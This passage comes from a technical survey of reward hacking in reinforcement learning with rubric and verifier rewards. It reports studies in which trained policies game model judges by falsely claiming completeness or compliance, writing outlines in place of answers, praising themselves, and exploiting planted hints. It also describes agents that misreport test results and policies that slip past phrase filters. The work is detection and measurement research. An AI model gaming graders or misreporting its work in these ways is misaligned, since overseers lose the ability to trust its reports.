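| Ordinary pass rate | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Verified pass rate | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Gap | 31.2 points | 21.3 points |

Unexplained jumps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, because longer derivations leave more room for harmless slips. On the problem about the moving point, for instance, the new policy worked out that two rounds return a point to its start, deduced the answer from that, and then made a sign error while checking its work.

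The verifier behind these figures was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used written descriptions of the same six kinds of error as its rubric. It was therefore grading a policy trained on rubrics it had generated itself. Mang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human annotators on 859 solutions and found 88 per cent agreement. Gemini passed only 9 of the 304 solutions that people judged unsound, but it rejected 93 of the 555 that people judged sound. Nearly a quarter of its rejections were therefore wrong by the human standard, although the paper describes such errors as very few. It rejected 16 per cent of the sound solutions from one policy and 17 per cent from the other, so its strictness doesn't explain the improvement.

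The verifier's rare false passes matter more at 1,024 attempts than one would expect from the agreement figure, because one is enough to count a problem as solved. If a policy writes 100 unsound solutions with the right answer and the verifier has a 3 per cent chance of passing each, the chance that at least one passes is 95 per cent. Both verified rates in the table may therefore be too high. Only 71 of the 859 checked solutions came from AIME, too few to measure the false-pass rate there.

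The change also looks smaller in the human verdicts than in the headline figures. Of the solutions with right answers that they checked, annotators judged 38 per cent unsound for the policy trained on answers and 33 per cent for the one trained on derivations, with a margin of error of about 6 points on the difference. The large fall in unexplained jumps comes from a count that excludes flawed solutions Gemini had given full rubric marks. Mang and colleagues leave these out because, they argue, the rubric could not have corrected them. But a policy trained to earn full marks probably earns them more often, including for flawed work, so the exclusion is likely to make that policy look better than it is.

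Even among solutions that received full marks from the reward model, 17.6 per cent were unsound. Rewarding steps can also introduce new faults. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a very small model rewarded only for its reasoning steps often wrote plausible steps that contradicted one another. This is a reason to keep some reward for the final answer.

### How early is the reward secured?

A reader can't find a shortcut that the written reasoning conceals. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, therefore measure how much of the reasoning the model needs before it can collect the reward. Their test, called TRACE, cuts a solution's reasoning at successive points, for example after each tenth. At each cut it forces the model to answer immediately, several times over, and records the average reward. If $\bar R(f)$ is that average when the model keeps a fraction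 $f$ of its reasoning, the score is the area under the curve:

$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 \bar R(f)\, df$$

A solution scores 0.2 if it earns no reward until 80 per cent of its reasoning is included and full reward from then on. A solution whose answer the model copied from a hint can earn full reward at every cutoff and so score 1. TRACE flags a solution when its score exceeds the average for the policy before training.

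To test it, Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted loopholes and trained models until the models exploited them. In one mathematics setting the prompt contained the right answer disguised as a problem number, and in another the reward accepted any negative number. Models learned to write ordinary-looking reasoning and then correct themselves to the planted number, or to put a minus sign in front of the result. The researchers identified true cases of hacking by swapping in a wrong hint, or by grading the answer again with the loophole closed.

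They compared TRACE with a larger model that read the full reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hacks caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. With the disguised answer in mathematics, TRACE came close to 1.0 and the larger model levelled off near 0.7. In programming, where the prompt contained a full solution, TRACE stayed at about 0.6 and the larger model below 0.1. TRACE also worked when only a quarter of the training problems had hints. In that setting, a language model that compared high-scoring with low-scoring cases correctly identified the problem number as the leak.

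The test measures how early a model can give its answer, and hacking is only one possible cause of an early answer. A model can answer an easy problem immediately, or guess from four options, and then write reasoning it didn't need. Training can also teach a model to keep writing long after it has settled on an answer, which raises all its scores. The test can miss hacking if the policy already exploited hints before training, because the threshold is then too high. It is useless when a policy writes no reasoning, as one small model learned to do in the programming experiments.

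Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, show that models often settle on an answer early without cheating. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on 40 reasoning tasks with no planted loophole and similarly measured how much cutting the reasoning changes the answer. Reliance on the reasoning fell during training on 19 tasks, and on 18 it finished close to zero. On tasks where the reasoning ended up both unused and uninformative, a model trained to answer directly was slightly more accurate than one trained to reason. The models had learned to do those tasks without written reasoning, which is not cheating. Because this change happened during training, comparing the trained model with its initial policy would probably not prevent a false alarm.

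TRACE is therefore more useful for choosing which solutions to investigate than for proving that a policy uses a shortcut. An investigator who suspects a particular shortcut can get much firmer evidence by changing the suspected hint, as Wang, Joshi and colleagues did to label their data. Using the TRACE score as a penalty in training would be risky, because a policy could learn to delay its answer while still using the shortcut.

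### Checking the grader's objections

A model that grades reasoning can miss faults or invent them, and training can encourage it to invent them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read proofs, list their faults and give a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The grader's reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is its score and $s$ is the score from human experts. If a proof deserved 0.5, the grader could earn full reward by giving 0.5 and reporting an error that wasn't there, which is an unsound success.

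Shao and colleagues added a second grader, a meta-verifier, which checks whether each alleged fault exists and justifies the score. They trained it on experts' ratings of the first grader's reports, then multiplied the first grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of each report, so a correct score with invented reasons receives little or no reward. The reports' average quality, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Because the meta-verifier also supplied the reward, the rise could partly reflect the first grader learning to satisfy it.

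The same check allowed the system to label new proofs without people. Several graders read each proof, and several meta-verifiers vote on each objection. The proof receives the lowest score that enough confirmed reports support, or full marks if no objection is upheld. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. Experts also marked the final system's competition proofs and gave it 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest. These expert marks are stronger evidence than the meta-verifier's own ratings.

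*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) relies more on human experts for the second check. Its meta-verifier compares the errors alleged by the grader with experts' annotations of the same proof, and is instructed not to regrade the proof itself. This makes the meta-verifier less likely to accept a persuasive but false objection, but an expert has to annotate every proof first.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested a grader that expands each step of a proof, lists the facts that the step relies on, and re-examines any alleged error before rejecting the proof. On 21 research-level proofs, it rejected all 10 invalid ones and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. A simpler method that checked one sentence at a time rejected 9 of the invalid proofs and accepted 9 of the valid ones, so both methods were right on 18 of 21. With only ten invalid proofs in the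 test, the more elaborate grader's true rate of passing invalid proofs could still be as high as 26 per cent. The three valid proofs it rejected all involved conventions that specialists leave unstated.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses one model to check each block of a proof against its stated premises and another to decide which objections are serious. The user sets how strict the second model should be. This is useful because a missing line that would get a journal submission rejected may be harmless in a homework answer.

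Missing steps are an especially common source of false passes. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports 17 solutions on which a completeness grader disagreed with GPT-5.4. Manual inspection showed that the grader had accepted 10 of them even though they left out an important step. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same weakness in rubric judges.

Some graders also reward text that only looks like reasoning. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, a single symbol or a stock phrase for introducing a solution made Llama-3-70B accept wrong answers 80.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 14.6 per cent for GPT-4o. A model can exploit a similar weakness by stating that its answer is correct.

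Model judges can accept a false premise in the problem they are grading. *QEDBENCH* (2026) included problems that asked for proofs of untrue statements. Human graders gave such "proofs" zero, but model judges rewarded them and took marks off solvers who had spotted the false premise. A second model that also accepted the premise would confirm those verdicts.

### What formal proof checking adds

If a model writes its argument as a formal proof, in a language such as Lean, a program can check the individual steps without anyone having to judge them. The program accepts the proof only if every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so stock phrases and a confident tone have no effect on the result.

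Formal proofs are also useful for testing model graders, because their verdicts can be checked against the program's, which are reliable. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), OpenAI's o3 correctly judged 81 per cent of its own proofs and 92 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini did about equally well on both sets. o3's results are a reason not to let a policy grade itself, although lower accuracy doesn't prove leniency, since a model may also be too hard on its own work.

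*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) points out that bugs have led even mature proof checkers to accept invalid proofs. A more common danger is that the model can mistranslate the question and then correctly prove the wrong statement. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025), both the proof checker and a person must therefore accept the result as a proof of the original theorem. A formal proof also doesn't establish that the accompanying explanation in ordinary language is correct, and most readers will use that explanation.

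### Sound reasoning that the model did not use

Even a flawless derivation may have played no part in producing the answer. A model that has read the answer in its prompt can write a valid proof of it afterwards. That proof passes verification, but TRACE may flag it. Both results are correct, because verification checks whether the proof is sound and TRACE checks whether the model relied on that reasoning to reach the answer. Soundness is enough for a student who wants an explanation, but not for a developer who wants to know whether the model will solve the next problem without a hint.

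Yu and colleagues measure separately whether a model uses its reasoning and whether that reasoning is sufficient by itself. To test sufficiency, they delete the answer from the reasoning and ask another model to infer it, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer. Sufficiency fell during training on 17 of the 40 tasks. Adding either measure to the reward raised both measures without reducing accuracy. A policy could cheat on the sufficiency measure by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when Yu and colleagues removed such copies.

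These checks are harder when graders have no agreed derivation to compare with. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to olympiad problems and compared model graders with experts. It measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Two experts reached 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 when given a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. Several models also graded too generously. On a seven-point scale, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 points too many and Kimi K2.5 about 2.2.

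Most tasks that need a rubric, unlike Olympiad problems, have no reference solution. In the bicarbonate example, a grader can check the arithmetic behind the 780 mEq line by line. But the advice to start with 150 rests on a judgement about risk, and two good doctors might defend different doses for different reasons. A grader that accepts only one argument would penalise one of them unfairly, but accepting any plausible argument would let a policy justify almost any dose.

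## Are the answer's claims about facts and about itself true?

A reader can check a derivation line by line, but answers also contain unsupported claims, such as that a trial supports the advice, that the answer covers everything the user asked for, or that a program passed its tests. A judge that accepts these claims without checking them gives the answer credit whether or not they are true.

Suppose the answer to the bicarbonate prompt still contains no dose but now ends by stating that it has given a specific dose for the first four hours. A judge that looks for a number will mark the criterion as not met, but a judge that looks for text resembling the criterion will find it in that false statement.

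### How an assertion comes to earn credit

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a policy that vouched for its own answers to science questions. One prompt asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each state of a physical system, under a minimum-separation constraint. The policy wrote that the derivation was complete, that the text was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The training judge gave it full marks for claiming to provide a derivation. Another policy wrote out explicit formulas for the same prompt and scored 0.648.

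The training judge, Qwen3-32B, had to return true or false for every criterion at once, with no explanation, and the task did not require it to find the passage that met a criterion. It may also have been a lenient grader to begin with. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested candidate judges, the related model Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited 31 per cent of all science criteria.

Claims of this kind are easy to produce because one sentence about completeness fits almost any prompt, while a derivation has to be worked out for each problem. The same sentence can also raise the score on several criteria at once. If one answer in a group includes it and scores higher as a result, GRPO makes the sentence more likely across prompts.

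The policy may have picked up the habit before reinforcement learning began. Wang, Shi and colleagues had first fine-tuned it to imitate answers by a larger model, which was given the rubric and told to maximise the score without mentioning the rubric. They suggest that some of those answers mixed claims of compliance with real content, and that training then reinforced the claims. The policy that wrote out the formulas had also learned from a teacher that was given the rubric, but through on-policy distillation, which trains a policy to match the teacher's word probabilities on the policy's own drafts.

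### Regrading without credit for bare claims

To measure how much of the score came from such claims, Wang, Shi and colleagues searched the answers for words and phrases that mention the rubric or describe the answer as correct, complete or well structured. They then told Qwen3-32B to regrade the flagged answers, giving no credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone and quoting supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer. Finally, they recomputed the flagged answers' scores with the original weights and left the other scores unchanged.

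They also ran a version in which the larger model was not told to maximise the score. The policy learned a different trick, writing an outline instead of an answer. Its response to a question about why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation contained instructions to provide a quantitative example and discuss the performance implications, but did neither, and received 30 out of 30. For this run, the researchers flagged answers with at least five bullet points that began with instructions such as "Discuss" or "Provide".

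| Policy | Pattern searched for | Answers flagged | Original score | Regraded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, step 600 | Claims of compliance | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Distilled, step 600 | Claims of compliance | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |
| Fine-tuned with the revised instruction, step 896 | Outlines | 42.6% | 0.677 | 0.362 |

In the first row, most of the loss came from the judge's second reading, which lowered the score to 0.422 before the check on quotations lowered it further. The same model that had awarded the credit withdrew it when the instructions changed, so finding this kind of judge error doesn't always require a stronger judge. But the new instructions combined a warning with a requirement for quotations, and the results don't show which of the two caused the drop.

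The second row is a poor control for the stricter instructions because only 1.7 per cent of the distilled policy's answers were regraded. Its average could have fallen by at most 0.017, however strict the new instructions were. The flagged answers in the first row lost 0.57 each on average. Ordinary answers might also have lost some of that under the new instructions, and regrading a random sample of unflagged answers would show how much.

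The size of the loss seems to depend on the grader and the answers. For the final comparison on held-out prompts, Wang, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini apply similar instructions to every answer. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter policy scored 0.815 and the distilled one 0.829, a far smaller difference than in the table. The two comparisons used different judges and prompts, and possibly different checkpoints. The instructions in the final comparison were also more cautious, letting GPT-4o-mini withdraw credit only when it was highly confident that the answer used a shortcut.

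### When every answer gets full marks

By step 600, the original judge gave full marks to all eight of the fine-tuned policy's answers on 41.2 per cent of prompts. On those prompts, only other parts of the reward, such as length penalties, could still make one answer's total reward higher than another's.

Full marks for a whole group can also mean that the policy has mastered the prompt, but that can't explain all the groups with full marks here. If they had all deserved their scores, they alone would have contributed 0.412 to the average, more than the regraded average of 0.404 for all prompts. Regrading must therefore have lowered the scores of some of these groups. A rising share of groups with full marks is a good reason to regrade them, particularly because the training score can't reveal further gaming once it reaches its ceiling.

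### Searching for self-praise

In an earlier study, *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) examined answers with unusually high rewards and found two recurring patterns, praise for the user's question and praise for the answer itself. They wrote a filter for both, and any answer that triggers it receives a null score, whatever its other merits. They report that the filter prevented sudden spikes in reward and allowed longer training, but they don't say how often it was right.

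He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, saw a policy add statements that it had followed all instructions. They added two criteria to every rubric. The answer had to be clean, without artefacts such as long self-evaluation, and its last sentence could not be cut off. They report that these criteria fully addressed the problem, but they support this with example answers rather than measured rates.

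Their examples show that a self-description can be true without being useful. A teacher asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class, and the policy trained without the extra criteria added a note after each joke explaining which requirements it met. Many of the notes were accurate, but they were useless to the children. Another prompt, for a birthday invitation, allowed only five exclamation points. One policy produced an invitation with more than a dozen, followed by a statement that it had used five and then several rewrites. A program that counted exclamation points could have shown that the statement was false.

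He and colleagues trained that policy with an untuned Llama 4 Maverick as judge. They trained a second policy with a version of the judge fine-tuned on human verdicts, which agreed better with people (an F1 of 0.728, compared with 0.515). The second policy's invitation made no claim about the exclamation points, but it also used more than five, so it still didn't comply.

Phrase matching also misses claims that are worded differently. Huang and colleagues' instructions target patterns such as "this response is" followed by a word of praise. "Nothing the question asks for is missing above" makes the same kind of claim but doesn't match that pattern. This matters more when the filter is part of the reward, because a policy penalized for certain phrases can learn to make the same claims in words the filter doesn't cover. The share of flagged answers will then fall without any improvement in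 the answers. Wang, Shi and colleagues applied their search only after training, so their policy had no incentive to avoid the listed phrases.

A rule against outlines will also flag good step-by-step advice, as Wang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge, and giving flagged answers a null score would penalize useful ones. Regrading is safer because a flagged answer keeps the credit its content supports.

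### Counting false claims

To check factual claims, the checker splits the answer into separate claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with a drug's name. It then judges each claim true or false, preferably against a reliable source. This gives the number of false claims and the share of claims that are false.

The number of errors per answer can rise even when the share of claims that are false stays the same. Suppose the base model's answer makes 20 claims, one of them false, and a checkpoint's answer makes 40, two of them false. The false share is 5 per cent in both, so the checkpoint's individual claims are no less reliable, but a patient who reads its longer answer sees twice as many errors. If errors occur independently at this rate, the chance that an answer contains none falls from $0.95^{20}$, or 36 per cent, to $0.95^{40}$, or 13 per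 cent.

Something close to this happened in the strong-judge medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues. As answers grew longer, they made more claims, including more false ones. When answers to the same prompt were compared across eight checkpoints, those that met more of the rubric contained more false claims, but not a higher share of them. Pooling all the prompts would have hidden this relation, because hard prompts tend to have both low scores and many errors.

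Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the rubric tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.42) and more false claims (0.18), but the share of their claims that were false was almost unrelated to how much of the rubric they met (−0.03). On HealthBench prompts, where answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, the three correlations were 0.15, 0.04 and −0.04. These correlations link errors to rubric scores, not to training time, so they don't prove that the false share stayed constant during training. On HealthBench, it generally held steady or rose.

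A rubric can include a criterion against false statements, but such criteria barely tracked the errors. They carried 3.6 per cent of the weight in the medical rubrics. Answers met them slightly more often at the end of training (39.1 per cent, up from 36.2), although the number of false claims had risen. Among answers to the same prompt, meeting these criteria had a correlation of 0.04 with the number of false claims, whereas a working check should have a clearly negative correlation. Noise from having so few of these criteria and errors by the claim checker may partly explain this. It is also hard for a judge to give one verdict on the truth of a long answer.

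### One verdict for the answer or one for each sentence

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for that last explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical rubrics with several rewards, then had GPT-5.4 judge whether each sentence of the answers was both correct and necessary. They also had GPT-5.4 compare the answers with the base model's, without showing it the rubric.

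| Reward | Average length (characters) | Sentences both correct and necessary | Win rate against base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2,432 | 46.6% | |
| Rubric | 9,195 | 25.5% | 3.1% |
| Rubric plus two criteria on the whole answer | 8,457 | 27.6% | 4.3% |
| Rubric combined with a check of each sentence | 4,312 | 47.7% | 44.0% |

The two added criteria required every claim to be correct and every part to be necessary. They barely helped, whereas checking the same two properties sentence by sentence made a large difference. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking each sentence, because the reward in the last row also gave those properties much more influence. Two extra items in a long rubric are easily outweighed, but that reward used the harmonic mean of rubric coverage and the share of good sentences, which stays low if either is low.

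The percentages in the table aren't shares of true claims, because a sentence can be correct but unnecessary. They also don't show changes in the total amount of useful text. If sentences stayed about the same length, training with the ordinary rubric reward roughly doubled the amount of correct and necessary text relative to the base model's answers, but the rest grew about fivefold, so readers would have to search harder for the useful material.

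Results also depend on what counts as one claim. Ryu and colleagues fail a whole sentence for a single error. If 5 per cent of claims are wrong, 5 per cent of sentences with one claim would fail, but 14 per cent of sentences with three would. A policy that learns to put more claims into each sentence will therefore seem less accurate by this measure, even if its claims are as reliable as before.

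### What claim checking misses

Claim checkers also make errors. Ryu and colleagues tested five candidate graders on 40 answers from the base model, and the graders' verdicts on correctness correlated at only 0.35 to 0.70 with the majority view of three frontier models. Because most claims are true, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose 5 of 100 claims are false, and a checker catches 4 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the 95 true ones. It raises about 9 flags, and more than half are wrong. If the policy then adds 100 true claims, the checker will raise about five more flags, so the number of claims flagged as false grows even though the policy has made no new errors. Experts therefore need to recheck a sample of both flagged and unflagged claims, as they do with votes in a preference test.

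Checking an answer's claims also can't reveal what the answer omits. An answer to the bicarbonate prompt that calculates 780 mEq and stops makes no false claims, but it leaves out the dose. A policy can reduce its number of false claims by claiming less, or reduce the share of its claims that are false by adding safe truisms. Both measures are therefore informative only alongside a measure of coverage, and testing whether each claim is needed guards against padding.

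Citations need three separate checks: whether the source exists, whether it contains the claim, and whether the claim bears on the question. A search would expose the invented trial in the padded bicarbonate answer, but not a citation to a real trial of bicarbonate in patients with a different condition. That paper might support the sentence that cites it without supporting the recommended dose. A judge that sees the reference but not the paper can at best check whether the source exists.

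### Comparing an agent's report with its log

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by editing files and running commands. It usually finishes with a message describing what it did. A rubric judge that reads only this message can't tell whether a test passed or never ran. The evidence is in the execution log, which records each command and its output.

A checker lists every action claimed in the final message and looks for the matching entry in the log. Suppose a coding agent reports that it fixed a bug and that all 42 tests passed. The log might confirm this, show that three tests failed, or contain no test command at all. It might also show that all 42 passed only before the agent's last edit, so the results don't cover the final code. The checker therefore needs each command's name and output, and the order of events.

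As with factual claims, both the number and the share of unsupported claims matter. It also helps to separate claims that the log contradicts from claims with no matching entry, because a missing entry can mean that the logging was incomplete. The agent must not be able to edit the log, or it could game this check too.

Checking the message's claims against the log will miss actions that the agent took but didn't mention, such as deleting a failing test. Finding those requires checking the logged actions against the message. Some claims also can't be verified from any log. An entry can show that the agent opened a file, but not that it reviewed the contents carefully, and a record of a passing test doesn't show that the test would have failed on faulty code.

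## What do the relations among criteria reveal?

Checking claims one at a time requires sources, logs and often experts. Examining the training judge's own output takes less work. The judge returns a verdict on every criterion, but the reward uses only the weighted total. The individual verdicts can show a change that doesn't appear in that total.

Two patterns in the scores may be signs of gaming. First, scores on criteria that should have little to do with each other may start to rise and fall together. For example, an answer to the bicarbonate prompt can give the dose without explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit, and vice versa. If answers tend to gain or lose both at once, the judge may be responding to something else, such as a confident tone. Second, scores that used to rise and fall together may diverge, as when answers keep adding medical content but become harder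 to read.

To detect the first pattern, the experimenter has to check whether the same answers pass both criteria. Averages aren't enough, because good training also raises many of them at once. Suppose two unrelated criteria each have a pass rate of 60 per cent. By chance, about 36 of 100 answers should pass both. If 50 do, the correlation between the two verdicts is (0.50 − 0.36)/0.24, or 0.58, and a common factor is affecting both.

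### A general impression that colours every mark

Thorndike (1920) found this pattern in officers' ratings of their men. According to the textbook *Procedures in Employment Psychology*, one rater's scores for the intelligence of 137 aviation cadets correlated at 0.58 with his scores for leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. For three other raters, physique correlated with intelligence at 0.31 on average. Thorndike called such correlations "too high and too even". Physique is a poor guide to intelligence, so each officer's general opinion of a man probably influenced every score he gave him. Psychologists call this the halo effect.

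If a model judge shows a halo effect, anything that improves its general impression of an answer can raise the answer's scores on many criteria at once. The false claims of compliance described above may have worked this way. A long rubric is meant partly to let errors on single criteria cancel out, and the halo effect makes them cancel less. By the formula given earlier for correlated judges, eight equally weighted criteria whose errors correlate at 0.3 reduce error only as much as about 2.6 independent ones would. GRPO then reinforces larger false differences between the answers' scores.

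Correlated marks don't prove halo, though, because good qualities often go together. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. Marks for the same trait from two methods should correlate, and more strongly than marks for different traits from one method. Suppose a judge and a group of doctors both mark 200 answers for accuracy and clarity, with these invented results.

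| Marks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy and judge's clarity | 0.80 |
| Doctors' accuracy and doctors' clarity | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy and doctors' accuracy | 0.50 |
| Judge's clarity and doctors' accuracy | 0.40 |

The judge's accuracy and clarity marks correlate strongly, but the doctors' do not, so the judge's correlation is not explained by accurate answers also being clear. The judge's clarity marks also predict the doctors' accuracy marks almost as well as its accuracy marks do. The judge's two marks therefore mostly reflect a single overall assessment of each answer.

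The comparison needs methods that don't share errors, and two language models may share them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary model judges with classifiers that return only probabilities, using 5,003 answer-criterion pairs that people had also marked. When one of the classifiers was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0 per cent of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched 50.3 per cent of the time. Human marks are a better second method, as is a program for anything it can count, such as length.

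### How much halo do model judges have?

Some model judges barely distinguish between the criteria they are given. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models compare chatbot answers on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions. The judges rated the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93.

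An earlier paper, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), applied factor analysis to 12,000 GPT-4o judgments on the same benchmark. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden scores that could account for many observed ones. Correctness, completeness and style merged, each correlating at 0.80 to 0.84 with a single hidden score. The three factors in the analysis imply a correlation of about 0.90 between completeness and style, but −0.28 between completeness and conciseness. GPT-4o thus marked conciseness as a separate quality, but Feuer and colleagues found that their judges ignored it in overall verdicts.

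The five criteria together often explained little of the overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues fitted equations that predict the verdict from the five marks. The best equation left 26 per cent of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and about 90 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. Under implicit aggregation, the judge's single rating may therefore depend on much besides the rubric.

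High correlations like these could still reflect answers that really are good or bad in every respect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to control for this. Twelve model judges marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, on its five official competencies. Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each mark from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency, then measured halo as the average correlation among the parts of the marks it didn't predict. Across judges, halo averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

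Sunkavalli had preregistered a comparison of this figure with the halo of trained human raters, which averaged 0.15 on two sets of English essays. The judges' halo was higher, but the two figures came from different essays, languages and marking schemes. When the judges marked the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, their halo was lower than the humans'. The judges' median was 0.19 on the first set, where the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47, and 0.37 on the second, where the raters had 0.53 and 0.59.

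The human marks were the same in both calculations, but the human halo figures rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 because the later calculation fitted people and judges together. A halo figure therefore means little by itself, and Sunkavalli regards the comparison with people as unresolved. To test whether halo grows during training, an experimenter should collect every checkpoint's answers to the same prompts and fit all the marks together.

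These studies show that judges have a weakness a policy could exploit, but they did not follow a policy through training to see whether it would.

### Does grading everything in one call create the correlation?

The judge often grades a whole rubric in a single call, as in the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues. Each verdict then follows the earlier ones in the same text, which could itself make them agree. Sunkavalli tested this by having six of the cheaper judges re-mark a sample of essays with a separate call for each competency. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This test was not in the registered plan, but the effect is large.

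Feuer and colleagues also tried marking one criterion at a time. The raw scores changed a great deal but the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same, so they conclude that joint marking did not cause the overlap between criteria. That conclusion is reasonable for chatbot rankings, but the result doesn't show how closely the marks for single answers move together, and GRPO uses those marks.

Separate calls seem to make little difference to accuracy. In a medical test by Mahmoud and colleagues, they changed agreement with human experts by less than 1.5 points, and Rao and Callison-Burch reached the same main conclusions with either procedure. This doesn't contradict Sunkavalli's result, because a judge that gets 10 per cent of verdicts wrong on each of two criteria is equally accurate whether its errors fall on the same answers or different ones. Agreement with experts therefore can't show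 whether separate calls are worth the expense. Rao and Callison-Burch note that separate calls multiply the number of requests by the number of criteria but raise the cost by much less.

### A total that rises while one part stalls

The evidence that criteria diverge comes from training runs. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained Qwen3-4B on 6,400 chat prompts with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Rubrics differ from prompt to prompt, so no single criterion can be tracked throughout training. Xia and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 sort every criterion into one of five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety boundary. An answer's score on a dimension is the weighted share of that dimension's criteria it meets.

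The total score kept rising during training, but communication style stopped improving. The policy's win rate on a newer version of Arena-Hard rose from 61.8 per cent before training to a peak of 70.8, then averaged 67.4 over steps 400 to 600. This is hacking by Wang and colleagues' definition but not by Laidlaw and colleagues', because the policy was still better than the untrained model.

The total could keep rising because it is an average of the dimensions, weighted by the points assigned to each. If four dimensions together hold 80 per cent of the weight and gain 10 points each, a 10-point loss on the fifth still leaves the total 6 points higher. Because gains elsewhere can offset a loss, training puts little pressure on the policy to maintain its score on a dimension with few points.

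### Measuring a fall relative to expectation

Dimensions overlap, which can hide a loss in one of them. A helpful answer usually communicates well, so gains in helpfulness tend to raise the communication score. To separate the dimensions, Xia and colleagues removed from each one whatever the dimensions earlier in their list could predict.

The two-dimensional case shows how this works. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be two dimension scores, rescaled so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let $r$ be their correlation. The best straight-line prediction of $v_2$ from $v_1$ is $r v_1$. The remainder, $v_2 - r v_1$, has variance $1 - 2r^2 + r^2$, which is $1 - r^2$. Dividing by the square root of this gives a remainder with a standard deviation of 1:

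$$u = \frac{v_2 - r\,v_1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.6, and during training $v_1$ rises by 1.0 while $v_2$ rises by 0.1. The change in $u$ is then

$$\frac{0.1 - 0.6 \times 1.0}{\sqrt{1-0.36}} = \frac{-0.5}{0.8} = -0.625$$

The decorrelated score $u$ falls sharply even though $v_2$ rose by 0.1, because the past relation led us to expect a rise of 0.6. A fall in $u$ therefore means that the dimension did worse than expected, which is a weaker finding than an actual decline.

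The result also depends on which dimension the experimenter lists first. If $v_2$ comes first, it keeps its raw rise of 0.1, and the decorrelated version of $v_1$ rises by (1.0 − 0.06)/0.8, or 1.175. Neither dimension falls, although the same scores show a marked decline when $v_1$ comes first.

The expectation also assumes that the correlation between the two scores across answers will hold as training changes those answers, which it may not. For example, if easy prompts produce high scores on both dimensions and hard prompts produce low scores on both, the dimensions will correlate even when improving one does nothing for the other. Computing the correlation among answers to the same prompt avoids this particular mistake.

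In the chat run, the decorrelated scores for factual reliability and communication style both fell. Because of the problems above, these falls alone would be weak evidence that the policy had sacrificed anything. Xia and colleagues traced the fall in communication style to training answers in which the policy listed irrelevant or redundant content to meet more criteria. They then plotted the raw scores, which involve no correlation or ordering, for the criteria about conciseness and found that they fell steadily.

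This second finding is much stronger. Conciseness criteria carried 33 per cent of the weight in communication style, so if their scores fell while the dimension's score stayed flat, its other criteria must have improved. A 5-point gain on two-thirds of the weight offsets a 10-point loss on the remaining third. A dimension's score can therefore hide a divergence just as the total does, on a smaller scale. The conciseness scores also fell even though the judge graded all the criteria in one call, which would tend to pull them up with the others.

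### What balancing the dimensions changed

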